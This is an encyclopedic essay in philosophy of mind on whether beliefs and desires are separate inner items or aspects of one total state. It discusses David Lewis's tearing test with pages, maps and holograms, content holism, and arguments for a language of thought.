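# Whether beliefs and desires are separate inner states or aspects of one whole state

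## Belief states, desire states and what carries them

To believe something is to take it to be true, and to desire something is to want it to be so. People explain one another's behaviour by citing the two together. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and she wants one. This explanation treats the belief and the desire as though each were a separate item inside Sydney that could influence what she does, or be missing, whatever else she thinks and wants. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether this is literally so. Some hold that a mind contains many beliefs, much as a page contains many sentences. Others hold that a person has a single, very rich state that represents how the world is, and that when we talk about particular beliefs we are describing aspects of that state. David Lewis, in *Reduction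 of Mind* (1994), posed the question by comparing a page of writing with a map and a hologram. The same question arises for desires.

### Attitudes and their content

Belief and desire are the standard examples of propositional attitudes, which are mental states of taking some stance toward a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and "snow is white" and its German translation "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) gives the general form "S A that P", where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a proposition. For example, Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, while somebody else may doubt or fear the same thing. Philosophers sort these attitudes into belief-like and desire-like ones by their "direction of fit", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains.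 A belief ought to match the world and is false if it does not. A desire is unsatisfied until the world matches it, but the mismatch does not make the desire mistaken.

The proposition is the attitude's content. Stalnaker and Lewis, among others, make this exact with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. The content of a belief is then the set of possibilities it leaves open. Suppose three towns, Alder, Birch and Cedar, lie along an east-west road, and only their order matters. Of the six possible orders, the belief that Alder is west of Birch leaves three open, and the belief that Birch is west of Cedar leaves open a different set of three. Only one order is in both sets, so the two beliefs together leave open only Alder, Birch, Cedar, from west to east.

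An agent's total belief state is everything about her that fixes how she takes the world to be, considered as one state. Its content is a single set B, the possibilities she has not ruled out. In this model she believes a proposition P exactly when P holds in every possibility in B (in symbols, B ⊆ P), so one set yields a great many beliefs. If B contains just one of the six orders, she believes 32 propositions about the order of the towns, because 32 of the 64 possible sets of orders include that one. Some of the 32 are informative and one is trivial (that the towns lie in some order or other). A long list of things someone believes is therefore no evidence that the state behind them has parts. Stalnaker (2004) makes the general point in *Lewis on Intentionality* that even a single map-like structure in a believer's head would determine many propositions that she believes.

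Most people are more confident of some things than of others, and the model can represent this by giving each possibility a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates degrees of belief with a bet. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a degree of belief of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is. The model treats a total desire state, which is everything that fixes how the agent wants the world to be, in a parallel way. It gives each possibility a utility, a number for how much the agent wants it. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, a reconstruction of Lewis's theory, approximates the content of a whole system of beliefs and desires by a single assignment of probabilities and utilities. Elliott also warns against looking for contents inside the head. On Lewis's view, we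 use contents to keep track of mental states much as physicists use numbers to keep track of temperatures, without expecting to find the numbers in warm objects.

The possible-worlds account of content has a well-known problem. Every mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 has the same content as the belief that the cosine of 0 is 1, and anyone who has the first has the second, which seems absurd. Stalnaker responds by treating mathematical beliefs as beliefs about sentences. A person can fail to believe that "the cosine of 0 is 1" expresses a truth, since those words might have meant something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers follow him. The problem matters later because a mind that stored sentences would easily keep the two beliefs apart.

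### The list and the sketch map

A carrier (philosophers also say "vehicle") is the physical or computational state that has a content, as distinct from the content itself. Suppose the towns are now 10 km apart and someone writes two sentences: Birch is 10 km due east of Alder, and Cedar is 10 km due east of Birch. Someone else draws three labelled dots in a row, a centimetre apart, with north at the top and a scale of one centimetre to 10 km. If readers of the sketch attend only to the positions of the dots, the sentences and the sketch leave open exactly the same possibilities. They are different carriers with the same content, and they differ in format, the way each is built so as to have its content.

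The list has a line for the distance from Alder to Birch but none for the 20 km from Alder to Cedar, which a reader has to work out. On the sketch, a reader can measure all three distances, but none has its own mark, because the dots that represent one distance also help to represent the others. A carrier is separable if it has parts that each carry the content of one belief or desire and that someone could add, remove or activate alone. It is holistic if it has content as a whole but no such parts. The list is clearly separable, and the sketch looks holistic, though philosophers dispute whether maps really are.

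The question is whether what carries a person's beliefs resembles the list or the sketch in this one respect. The best-known case for the list is the language of thought, the hypothesis that thinking uses inner symbols combined by rules, as words combine into sentences.

Even that view does not need a stored sentence for every belief. Someone who knows that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. Defenders of stored sentences usually reply that people believe most of these things only implicitly, meaning that the mind has no sentence for them but could quickly derive one from what it does store. Their claim of separability then applies directly to the stored beliefs and only indirectly to the implicit ones. The reply also leaves it vague which beliefs a person holds implicitly, because quickness is a matter of degree.

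### Folk psychology and functional role

A belief and a desire can have the same content but differ in functional role, that is, in what typically causes them and what they typically cause. Block (1998), in *Holism*, compares the belief that one will win the lottery with the desire to win it. Only the belief leads to test-driving a Ferrari. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides the role of belief into three kinds of condition. Input conditions concern how beliefs arise, usually from evidence, as when a traveller sees a signpost and comes to believe that Cedar lies to the east. Output conditions concern action. If she wants to reach Cedar, she sets off east. Internal conditions concern the effects of beliefs on other mental states, as when she infers that she will have the morning sun in her eyes.

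These generalisations come from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people by what they believe and want. Lewis treats it as a theory that people know tacitly, as they know the grammar of their language. They can tell whether a particular explanation conforms to it, but they cannot write down its principles. He then defines each mental state as whatever typically occupies the role that folk psychology gives it. Because beliefs lead to action only together with desires, this looks circular. Lewis avoids the problem by defining all the states at once. If folk psychology had just three names for mental states, L, M and N, M would be the second in a trio of states that together occupy the whole pattern of causes and effects.

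Such a definition doesn't specify what the occupant is made of. Lewis's candidates include neural activity, currents on a silicon chip and the jangling of an enormous assemblage of beer cans. The definition may also leave open how the occupant is organised internally. Lewis often wrote about beliefs in the plural, but in *Reduction of Mind* the unit that has content is "the entire system of beliefs and desires", which may or may not divide further. Elliott quotes a 1986 letter in which Lewis was sure that the belief system splits somehow, and equally sure that folk psychology gives no good guidance on how.

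Most of a person's beliefs are idle at any given moment. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, though the thought rarely crosses his mind. He has a standing belief all the while, and an active, or "occurrent", one only when the thought comes up. The same is true of desires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone may want for months to propose to a partner without always being conscious of it, and that an attitude can influence a decision without being conscious. Harry's single active thought does not show that he fetched a single stored item, though his case may suggest that picture. A traveller can read one distance off the sketch map and think about nothing else, even though no part of the map represents that distance alone.

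### Three questions about the whole state

One belief state easily yields many propositions, so whether the total belief state divides into beliefs has to be a question about what carries the content. The question is whether the state that makes Sydney walk to the fridge has a part that carries the content that there is beer in the fridge, and whether that part could come, go or act without the rest.

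The total desire state might divide into separate desires even if the total belief state does not divide into separate beliefs. A person might keep track of the world with something like a map and keep her wants in something like a list, or the reverse.

Behaviour results from the belief state and the desire state together, so it is hard to tell what each contributes. A man who expects rain takes an umbrella if he wants to stay dry, but a man with the same expectation who enjoys getting wet leaves his at home. Stalnaker makes the general point that almost any attribution of beliefs will make sense of what someone does if the interpreter adjusts the desires to suit, and vice versa. Further evidence, such as what caused the states, may narrow the choice. If it did not, and if the brain kept no separate carriers for the two, then "belief" and "desire" would name aspects of a single state.

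### Two theses called holism

Philosophers more often use "holism" for a thesis about content, which is easily confused with holism about carriers. Block defines mental holism as the view that a belief's place in a web of other beliefs determines its content. Suppose that Ani and Sanjay both believe that salmon are fish, but only Ani believes that whales are fish too. A content holist holds that their beliefs about salmon differ slightly in content, while an atomist holds that they share exactly the same belief, because its content does not depend on its relations to other beliefs. Molecularism is an intermediate view, on which content depends on a small part of the web, such as the link between "bachelor" and "has never married".

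Block traces the best-known argument for meaning holism to W. V. Quine. An experiment tests a statement only together with background theory, assumptions about the apparatus and some logic and mathematics, and a scientist who gets an unwelcome result could give up any of these. If a statement's meaning is its method of confirmation, as the logical positivists held, then no statement has a meaning by itself. The positivist premise is the weak one, but there are other arguments for holism. Physics students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, with no prior vocabulary in which to define them. Defining mental states by their functional roles also leads to holism. If one person's pains lead to "damn" and another's to "darn", then a definition of pain by its role in the whole mind makes their pains different states, and the difference spreads to every belief and desire that interacts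 with pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Meaning Holism* (2014) also lists Donald Davidson among the holists who tie the meaning of a word to all the beliefs a speaker could express with it.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argue that content holism would undermine psychology. It is a plausible law that believing one is in immediate danger releases adrenaline, but if a belief's content depends on all of a person's other beliefs, hardly any two people share that belief. Holism also makes changing one's mind puzzling. Someone who accepts that Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon and later rejects it has changed the inferences the sentence supports, so what she now rejects is not quite what she once accepted. Holists usually reply that similar content is enough. Block, who has defended that reply, concedes that no one has worked out what the dimensions of similarity are.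 He has a better answer about laws, which is that a science can generalise over contents without naming any, as in the rule that people who want a goal and believe an action is necessary for it will try to perform that action. Fodor, at the opposite extreme from holism, allows for a mind with only one belief.

None of this establishes how the head stores anything. Stalnaker shows that each kind of holism can hold without the other. If the suburbs of Fitzroy and Collingwood are swapped on a map of Melbourne, most of what the map represents stays the same, even though no piece of it matched a single proposition. Conversely, a text can have one sentence for each proposition, yet a small edit can change what all the remaining sentences mean.

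In the example of the three towns, suppose that each name on the written list means whichever place best fits everything the list contains under that name, and that the list includes the sentence "Birch has a cathedral". If someone crosses that sentence out, "Birch" now means whichever place best fits what is left, so the line about Birch and Alder has a new content even though its wording is the same. (Stalnaker argues that Lewis's own theory of how language gets its meaning has this effect.) On the sketch map, each dot might instead stand for its town because a surveyor marked it there on a visit. Each dot would then have its reference independently of the others, and redrawing Cedar would leave Alder's dot standing for Alder. A lone dot still represents no distance, so no part of the map would be a single belief, even though the content of each dot is fixed separately.

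Stalnaker distinguishes a further thesis, that a theory of content should begin with what makes a whole system of attitudes fit a person's circumstances and behaviour, and only then assign contents to any parts. He accepts this one and thinks Lewis did too. It is compatible with there being sentences in the head, since the theorist may have to look at the whole system to find out what each sentence means. Jackman likewise observes that a philosopher can be a holist at one level and an atomist at another, and gives Davidson as the example.

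Content holism does bear on separability in one way. If removing one sentence changes the meaning of all the others, then nobody can lose exactly one belief and keep the rest unchanged, even if beliefs are stored as a list of sentences in the head. Each sentence would still be a separate item that could be removed. But a defender of separate beliefs who also accepted content holism would have to say that the remaining beliefs stay nearly the same, and would then need to supply the measure of similarity that Block finds missing.

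## Lewis's test for separate beliefs: the page, the map and the hologram

Lewis's argument is about what carries a person's beliefs, and it applies whether or not the content of each belief depends on the others. In *Reduction of Mind* he argues against an imaginary philosopher he calls Strawman, who holds that everyday psychology already includes a language of thought. Strawman thinks that someone who believes that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy has an inner sentence with that meaning in her "belief box", a metaphor for whatever role makes a sentence a belief. Lewis doubted that anyone held exactly this position but thought many came close. Stalnaker names Michael Devitt, Jerry Fodor and Hartry Field as philosophers who resemble Strawman.

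Lewis looks for a difference between language and other kinds of representation that could matter to the dispute, and finds it in how the parts of a representation relate to the whole. He thinks the dispute would be trivial if it were about whether thinking is somehow analogous to language, because anything is analogous to anything else in some respect. It can't be about whether there is literal writing inside the head either, because nobody supposes that there is.

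### Tearing the paper

Suppose a piece of paper represents, among other things, that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy. Lewis asks whether someone could tear out a snippet with exactly that content. If the paper is a page of writing, perhaps they could, since "Collingwood is east of Fitzroy" may be one of the sentences on it. If it is a street map, any snippet that shows Collingwood east of Fitzroy will also show other things, such as that the two suburbs are adjacent and that a street runs along the border. Lewis also sees no way to remove all the information about their size and shape.

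The tears have to follow sentence boundaries. Otherwise, someone could tear off the last five words of "It is not true that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy" and get a snippet that contradicts the page. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the sentence "the candidate from Trenton has a toupee", in which "Trenton has" is not a grammatical unit. A careless tear there would leave "Trenton has a toupee". This is why Lewis says that one belief, for Strawman, would be a whole sentence in the belief box, not a clause inside one.

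Lewis turns the example into a general test. He writes that mental representation resembles language in so far as "parts of the content are the content of parts of the representation". The three towns from the previous section help to make this exact. Suppose someone writes two sentences on a page, "Alder is west of Birch" and "Birch is west of Cedar". Together they allow only one order, so 32 propositions about the order are true according to the page. Only three of these are the content of some part of the page, namely the two that the sentences express separately and the one they express together. That Alder is west of Cedar is also true according to the page, but no part of the page has that content. Even a page of writing therefore meets the condition for only some of its content, so the test is fair to inner sentences only if it leaves out implicit beliefs.

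The page does have one property that the street map lacks, which is that it divides into single propositions without loss. If its sentences leave open the sets of possibilities P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ, then the whole page leaves open exactly the possibilities that all these sets share:

B = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

Someone could cut apart the sentences on a page and shuffle them without losing information, provided that none relies on its neighbours, as a sentence beginning with "it" might. Cutting a map into squares and shuffling them would lose the information about where they lie in relation to one another.

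A very sparse map comes closer to passing. If Alder is torn off the sketch of the three towns, and readers consider only the dots' positions, the remaining piece gives the distance from Birch to Cedar and nothing else. But the sketch can't be torn into one piece for each distance, because two of the distances involve the Birch dot. Lewis's claim is safest for maps that show a lot, and philosophers dispute how well his test separates maps from sentences in general.

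### How a hologram stores a scene

Lewis adds that a hologram differs from a page of writing even more than a map does. A hologram is a record of light that lets a viewer see a scene in three dimensions. According to Union College, Dennis Gabor proposed the technique in 1947 and named it from the Greek words for "whole" and "message".

In ordinary photography, a lens focuses the light from each point of the scene onto one point on the film, and the film records how bright that light is. Each patch of film therefore depends on one patch of the scene. If someone tears off the corner of a photograph, whatever was in that corner is missing.

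To make a hologram, one splits a laser beam in two. Half of the light scatters off the scene onto a photographic plate. The other half, the reference beam, reaches the plate without touching the scene. Because laser light has a single wavelength and its waves stay in step, the two halves form a stable pattern where they meet, strong where two crests meet and weak where a crest meets a trough. The plate records this pattern as microscopically fine stripes, or fringes. Because there is no lens, light from every point of the scene reaches every point of the plate, according to notes from the University of Mississippi, so the fringes in any small region depend on the whole scene. The reference publisher EBSCO says the plate looks like a series of grey smudges in normal light. When the reference beam passes through the plate again, the fringes bend it into a copy of the light that came from the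 scene, and a viewer sees the scene as if it were still there.

If the plate breaks, the fringes on each fragment still depend on every visible point of the scene, so each fragment still shows the whole scene. Nave, in the online physics reference HyperPhysics, adds that a fragment shows the scene from only one perspective. This limit matters for a chessboard, where a pawn may hide the king behind it, but hardly matters for a flat object such as a map.

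A smaller fragment also gives a blurrier image. If a fragment has width w, the finest detail it can show is roughly λd/w, where λ is the wavelength of the light and d is the distance to the object. For example, if a hologram of a street map is made from 30 cm away in red light with a wavelength of 0.00063 mm, a fragment 1 mm wide can show details down to about 0.2 mm, which is enough to read most street names. A fragment a tenth as wide blurs anything smaller than about 2 mm, so the street names are lost, but suburbs several centimetres across can still be seen in their places. This is what Lewis means by saying that detail disappears in a blur while the arrangement of the suburbs, if the map showed it prominently enough, remains to the last.

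A fragment of the hologram represents everything the whole plate does, but more vaguely, whereas a snippet of a map leaves out the distant suburbs. Everything true according to the fragment is also true according to the plate, so in a loose sense the fragment carries part of the plate's content. But nobody could break off a piece that carries only the fact about Collingwood and Fitzroy. Lewis suggests that connectionist networks, computer models made of many simple linked units, are like holograms in this respect.

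### Bogus and genuine plurals

If beliefs can be counted, each belief should be a part of the carrier, and that part's whole content should be one thing the person believes. A mind that stores sentences has such parts, but one that stores something like a street map does not. Lewis concludes that for a map-like mind, "beliefs" is a "bogus plural". People would have beliefs the way they have the blues or the mumps, which can't be counted. Similarly, Byrne (2021), in *Concepts, Belief, and Perception*, points out that "having the concept dog" seems to stand for a relation to a particular thing but might be an idiom like "Jerry's sake".

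Lewis argues that a map has no clear smallest unit of content that could be counted as a single belief, because no snippet clearly has content while all its smaller parts clearly lack it. A scrap that shows a street corner shows that two streets meet, and half of that scrap may show that a street runs north. Further cutting eventually leaves a speck of coloured ink that represents nothing, but there is no definite point at which the content disappears.

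Lewis does not assert that the mind is map-like, so his conclusion about the plural is conditional. He thinks grammar cannot settle the matter and everyday psychology leaves it open.

The example of shivers shows how a doubtful plural could turn out to be genuine. Lewis would not call a single cycle of vibration "one shiver". But suppose one firing of a control neuron makes a person shiver for four seconds, and the neuron fires every two seconds during a long bout. Lewis thinks the shivering set off by one firing could then well count as one shiver, and the bout would consist of overlapping shivers. A twenty-second bout would contain nine shivers, starting every two seconds from 0 to 16 seconds. Two would be under way at once for most of the bout, though an observer would see one continuous tremor.

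There are nine shivers because there are nine separate triggers, even though the shivers overlap in time and use the same muscles. Lewis does not develop the parallel, but it suggests a way for beliefs to be separate that the tearing test would miss. Perhaps each belief involves much the same brain cells as the others, so that no part of the brain carries just one, yet each can become active by itself. Finding such a mechanism would be a reason to call the plural genuine, so the tearing test alone cannot show that it is bogus.

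### Beliefs as causes

Even if the mind is map-like, people could still use the phrase "the belief that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy". Lewis considers whether it might refer to the proposition, which is true according to the map, or to the state of having some map or other on which Collingwood is east of Fitzroy. He has no objection to either usage, as long as nobody assumes that a belief in this sense can cause anything.

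Having some map or other is a disjunctive state, since it means having this map, or that one, or a third, and so on. In the example of the three towns, there are 63 possible total belief states, one for each non-empty set of orders of the towns. In seven of these states, Alder is west of Birch in every order left open. To believe that Alder is west of Birch is to be in one of these seven.

Suppose a traveller in Birch knows the exact order of the towns, wants to reach Alder, and sets off west. Her total belief state, together with her desires, causes her to set off. But the same belief state also puts her in 31 disjunctive states, one for each proposition she believes that leaves more than one order open. If these states were causes too, her setting off would have 31 more causes, including one for the trivial belief that the towns lie in some order or other. Earlier in *Reduction of Mind*,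 Lewis calls this sort of double-counting absurd. Meat fried in Footscray has the property of being either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora, but this property does not cook it.

It is still correct to explain that the traveller went west because she believed that Alder was west of Birch, if this means that she had beliefs (bogus plural) according to which, among other things, Alder was west of Birch. Lewis holds that to explain something is to give information about how it came about, and that this information can take many forms. For example, we can correctly explain that a lift's alarm sounded because the load was over 600 kg, even if the load was 640 kg and being over 600 kg was not a further cause in addition to weighing 640 kg.

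The comparison with the meat may be unfair to beliefs, however. Frying in one suburb and boiling in another have little in common, but all the maps on which Collingwood is east of Fitzroy may share a feature. If they have north at the top, the mark for Collingwood is to the right of the mark for Fitzroy. Lewis warns against seeing variety where there is a common description. He imagines two calculators with the same design, each with a switch that determines which of two registers holds the number to be carried. If the switches are in different positions, it would be a mistake to conclude that different kinds of state do the carrying, because in both machines a state of the selected register does it. By the same reasoning, the relation between the two marks could be a single feature of many different maps, and a mechanism that used the map could respond to it. There would then be something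 that deserved to be called the belief that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy, and it could cause behaviour.

Beliefs stored as a map would not be fully separable, because moving one mark changes its distance or direction from other marks. Lewis's causal argument is strongest when carriers with the same content have no such feature in common.

### The map in Ramsey and Armstrong

David Armstrong, whom Lewis calls his closest ally on these matters, had already described belief in terms of marks on a map. *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (Armstrong 1973) treats beliefs about particular matters of fact as structures in the mind that "map" reality. Its chapter *Concepts and Ideas* starts from the idea that anyone who believes a complex proposition must have a belief state of matching complexity. Armstrong pictures the belief that Perth is to the west of Sydney as a mark labelled "Perth" to the left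 of a mark labelled "Sydney". He uses the map to explain the inner structure of one belief, while Lewis uses it to cast doubt on whether there is such a thing as one belief.

Both uses have a precedent in Frank Ramsey's paper "General Propositions and Causality". Ramsey completed it in 1929, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*, and Richard Braithwaite published it after Ramsey's death. In *Foundations of Mathematics and Other Logical Essays*, Ramsey (1931) writes that a belief "of the primary sort" is "a map of neighbouring space by which ...". Lewis quotes part of this phrase but applies it to a person's beliefs as a whole. Ramsey describes each primary belief as a map, so his wording doesn't support the idea that the plural "beliefs" is bogus.

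Ramsey wanted to contrast primary beliefs with general ones, such as the belief that all men are mortal. A map remains a map however much detail we add to it. But if we tried to extend it to infinity, we could not take it in or steer by it, and, as Ramsey remarks, our journey is over before we need its remoter parts. He therefore treats a general belief as a general statement together with a habit of forming particular beliefs, rather than as a very large map. A person who believes that all men are mortal is ready to regard any man she meets as mortal. Armstrong likewise treats general beliefs as dispositions, which extend the map or link parts of it.

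If they are right, a total belief state includes both a map and habits or rules for adding to it, and the habits or rules may well be separable. Someone could acquire or lose the habit of regarding arsenic as poisonous while keeping all her other habits, even if the map she steers by has no parts that are single beliefs.

### The whole system as the unit

Lewis treats the whole system of beliefs and desires as the unit that has content, but he insists that he is no less a realist for it. The system is an inner state that causes behaviour and changes in response to perception, and he withholds judgement only about whether it divides into parts with contents of their own. The system's content is whatever makes best sense of the behaviour that a state of this kind typically causes.

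McGinn, in *The Bundle Theory of Belief*, reaches a similar position by observing that no action results from a single belief and a single desire. Because a person acts on an interconnected web of them, McGinn concludes that the psychological unit is the bundle, however distinct the propositions may be. This does not settle Lewis's test, which is about whether beliefs have separate carriers. Beliefs could have separate carriers and still produce an action only together, just as the stones in an arch hold up a wall only together, though each is a separate stone that a builder could take away.

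### Sentences with a single content

The sentence "San Francisco is north of Los Angeles" expresses only that one city is north of the other, not how large they are or how far apart. Margolis and Laurence (2002), in *Lewis's Strawman*, use this to argue that thoughts cannot be like maps. Language expresses thought, they reason, and understanding a sentence generally means having a thought with the same content. So there must be a thought whose content is just that San Francisco is north of Los Angeles, and thoughts must differ from maps in the same way that sentences do. Margolis and Laurence do not press the objection, but if it worked, it would show that some mental states pass Lewis's test.

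Lewis's best reply starts from a criticism that Stalnaker makes of him. Stalnaker objects that the noun "beliefs" refers to the propositions a person believes, not to whatever carries them. The plural is then genuine even if the carrier is a single map, because the map determines many propositions. This is a fair correction to Lewis's remark about grammar, but it doesn't affect his claim about carriers. It also exposes an ambiguity in the argument from language. "A thought with just this content" can mean a single proposition that someone thinks, or an inner item that has that proposition as its entire content. Our use of sentences to express our thoughts shows that there are thoughts of the first kind, but not that there are any of the second. If a traveller measures the sketch map and says that Cedar is 20 km from Alder, the sentence has a single content, although the sketch has no separate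 mark for that distance.

The reply is less convincing for sentences that the hearer rejects. Someone can understand the sentence "San Francisco is south of Los Angeles" and think it false. Her map of California shows the opposite, so she must understand the sentence through some other state, at least for a moment. That state seems to be no richer than the sentence, since she need not imagine the cities any particular distance apart. Lewis could accept this too, because his claim is about how a mind stores what it takes to be true. The hearer's momentary state might consist largely of the words themselves, repeated silently, even if her beliefs are stored in a map-like form.

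Someone whose beliefs were stored as a map would have to translate the map into sentences to tell another person the way, and translate sentences into changes to the map when she believed what she heard. She would have less translating to do if her beliefs were stored as sentences. This favours inner sentences, but only modestly, because she would still have to turn what she saw into sentences before storing it.

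## The case for sentence-like beliefs

Defenders of inner sentences have better arguments than the one about the effort of translating a map into words. Their view is the language of thought hypothesis, and philosophers often call the inner code it describes Mentalese. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares Mentalese, which is not English or any other spoken language, to the machine language of a computer. William of Ockham gave the first systematic account of such a code in about 1323, and Jerry Fodor revived the idea in *The Language of Thought* (1975).

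### One belief, one sentence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* distinguishes two claims within the hypothesis. The first, the representational theory of thought, is that someone believes that P if and only if she stands in a particular relation to an inner representation that means that P. The second, compositionality, is that complex representations have simpler ones as parts, and that the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they are arranged. Present-day defenders accept both claims, and usually add that Mentalese, the proposed language of thought, has counterparts of "and", "or", "not" and "if".

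The "belief box" stands for the relation in the first of these claims. A sentence is in the belief box if it serves as a premise in reasoning and combines with desires to produce action. The same sentence in the "desire box" would have different effects. Suppose someone has I GO SNOWSHOEING in her desire box and IF I GO OUTSIDE NOW, I GO SNOWSHOEING in her belief box. A mechanism that detects the shared part can combine the two and send her outside. Antony (2023), in *Never not the best*, argues that this explains why her belief and desire both cause her to go and make it rational for her to do so. Other theories can explain the causation, since any physical state can have effects, but Antony thinks they struggle to explain the rationality.

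Fodor required a stored sentence only for beliefs that have effects, a restriction he expressed in the slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". He did not require one for implicit beliefs, such as most people's belief that there are no elephants on Jupiter.

Daniel Dennett objected with a story about a chess program. The designer of a rival program remarked that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". This was a good guide to playing against it, yet nothing in the program meant "I should get my queen out early". Fodor answered that the program explicitly represents positions on the board but has no explicit rule about its queen. The rule is implicit in how the program operates, just as people follow rules of inference that they never call to mind. This seems right, but it implies that some of what we ordinarily call beliefs would be ways of handling sentences,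 with no corresponding sentences in the belief box.

### Productivity

Anyone who can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter can also think that she gave it to John's daughter's daughter, or to John's daughter's daughter's daughter. There seems to be no longest thought of this kind, but a brain is finite and can have only finitely many basic symbols. Fodor concluded that the mind must build its thoughts by repeatedly applying rules of combination, as a grammar does, because nothing else could produce unboundedly many thoughts from finitely many symbols.

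The usual objection is to the first premise, because nobody has had infinitely many thoughts, and limits on memory and lifespan mean that nobody will. Fodor's defenders reply that these limits affect performance and not the underlying competence, but a critic can treat unlimited competence as a convenient idealisation that needs no explanation.

The argument doesn't require infinitely many thoughts, however. A mind with 1,000 names and 100 words for relations between two things could form 100 million simple thoughts (1,000 × 1,000 × 100). People also readily understand questions they have never encountered, such as how many kilograms of fresh citrus are shipped to Antarctic research stations each year. It is hard to see how they could do so without combining something. But the finite version doesn't show that the combining has to be sentence-like.

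### Systematicity

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity (1988) starts from the observation that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The same holds for practically any relation, which can't be a coincidence. If the first thought consists of the inner words JOHN, LOVES and MARY, a thinker who has it already has everything she needs for the second. The argument doesn't assume that thinkers have an infinite capacity for thought.

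They were criticizing connectionism, the attempt to explain thinking by the kind of network that Lewis compared to a hologram. They argued that although someone could build a systematic network, one could just as easily build a network that represents John's loving Mary but cannot represent Mary's loving John. Connectionism as such therefore does not explain why all the minds we know of are systematic.

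Kenneth Aizawa turned this complaint against the language of thought hypothesis itself. As Phillips (2024) summarises the objection in *A category theory perspective on the Language of Thought*, inner words yield systematicity only if the rules of combination allow all the relevant arrangements, and the hypothesis assumes this without explaining it. We can imagine a Mentalese whose grammar allows JOHN only before LOVES and MARY only after it. It would have words, and the meanings of its sentences would depend on their parts, but its user could never think that Mary loves John. Brian McLaughlin replies that the unrestricted rules are a core principle of the theory, not an ad hoc addition. That may be so, but a connectionist could then also make systematicity a core principle of her theory. It is more convincing to argue only that systematicity is easier to achieve with inner words than with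 most alternatives. Maps may be an exception, since their parts can also be rearranged.

Other critics, including Dennett, think that Fodor and Pylyshyn exaggerated how systematic thought is. Much of the evidence comes from what people say and understand, so it doesn't cover infants and animals. For these cases, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a creature that can learn that one thing bears a relation to another can also learn the reverse.

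### Inference

Someone who can infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and it is dark" can make the same inference with any other pair of claims. If her thoughts are inner sentences, one operation explains this ability. It finds the symbol for "and" and detaches the sentence on one side, whatever that sentence is about. Fodor thought inner sentences also solved an older puzzle about how a physical thing can be rational. A machine that responds only to the shapes of symbols can derive truths from other truths if it has the right rules.

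But people accept invalid arguments when they like the conclusion. Terence Horgan and John Tienson contend that people break the rules of logic more often than they would if their minds worked by applying those rules.

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The Best Game in Town*, defend sentence-like beliefs with experiments on snap judgements. The premises "all birds fly" and "penguins are birds" entail "penguins fly", which is false. People take longer to call such a conclusion false when the premises entail it than when they do not. This happens even when the experimenters tell them to ignore logic and judge only whether the conclusion is believable, and even when a second task occupies their working memory. The second task makes it less likely that they are silently rehearsing the argument in English. So people can detect logical form quickly and without trying.

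Researchers also disagree about whether the inner words have to be literal pieces of the inner sentence. Fodor and McLaughlin hold that JOHN must be physically present whenever JOHN LOVES MARY is. Paul Smolensky and others designed networks in which the pattern of activity for the whole thought contains no separate pattern for John, although a further computation can recover one. Murat Aydede thinks such a network might still have a language of thought. If he is right, a mind could have a language of thought and fail Lewis's tearing test even for single words.

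### Six properties

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues make little use of productivity and systematicity. They look instead for six properties that they take to be typical of language-like formats:

- Discrete constituents. One can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and leave the other words alone. In a picture of a pink square, the part that shows the colour also shows the shape.
- Role-filler independence. JOHN is the same symbol whether John is the lover or the loved.
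- Predicate-argument structure. A predicate applies to a subject to give something true or false, as in "John smokes".
- Logical operators, such as NOT, AND, OR and IF.
- Inferential promiscuity. The representations can serve in inferences automatically, without help from spoken language.
- Abstract content. A symbol can stand for bottles in general, with no particular shape or colour.

They predict that the six properties cluster, so that finding one in some part of the mind makes the others more likely there, but they don't insist that a language of thought must have all six. They mostly test this where spoken language is least likely to interfere, in vision, infants, animals and fast judgement. They also accept that minds use other formats, such as pictures and maps.

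McGrath, Russin and colleagues (2023), in *Properties of LoTs*, ask whether the six properties are signs of a language of thought or are what having one consists in. If they are signs, some underlying mechanism must explain why they cluster. In their reply to commentators, *The Language of Thought Hypothesis as a Working Hypothesis in Cognitive Science*, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues say they are unsure. They lean towards the view that the properties are signs, but concede that the mechanism is still basically unknown.

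### Remembering the book but not its colour

When we watch something move, our visual system keeps a temporary record of it, which psychologists call an object file. In a standard experiment, two shapes on a screen each briefly display a feature. The features vanish, the shapes move, and a feature appears in one of them. People identify this feature faster if the same shape displayed it before. Robert Gordon and David Irwin found that this advantage remains when the first display is a picture of an apple and the second is the word "apple". In a related study with words, the advantage did not appear for words that are only associated, such as "bread" and "butter". The record therefore seems to contain a category, and not just an image or a set of associations.

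People can remember some features of an object and forget others. Timothy Brady and colleagues (2013) found that people can forget whether a book was open or closed but still remember its colour, or the other way round. People also mix up features between objects, such as by remembering one object as having another's colour.

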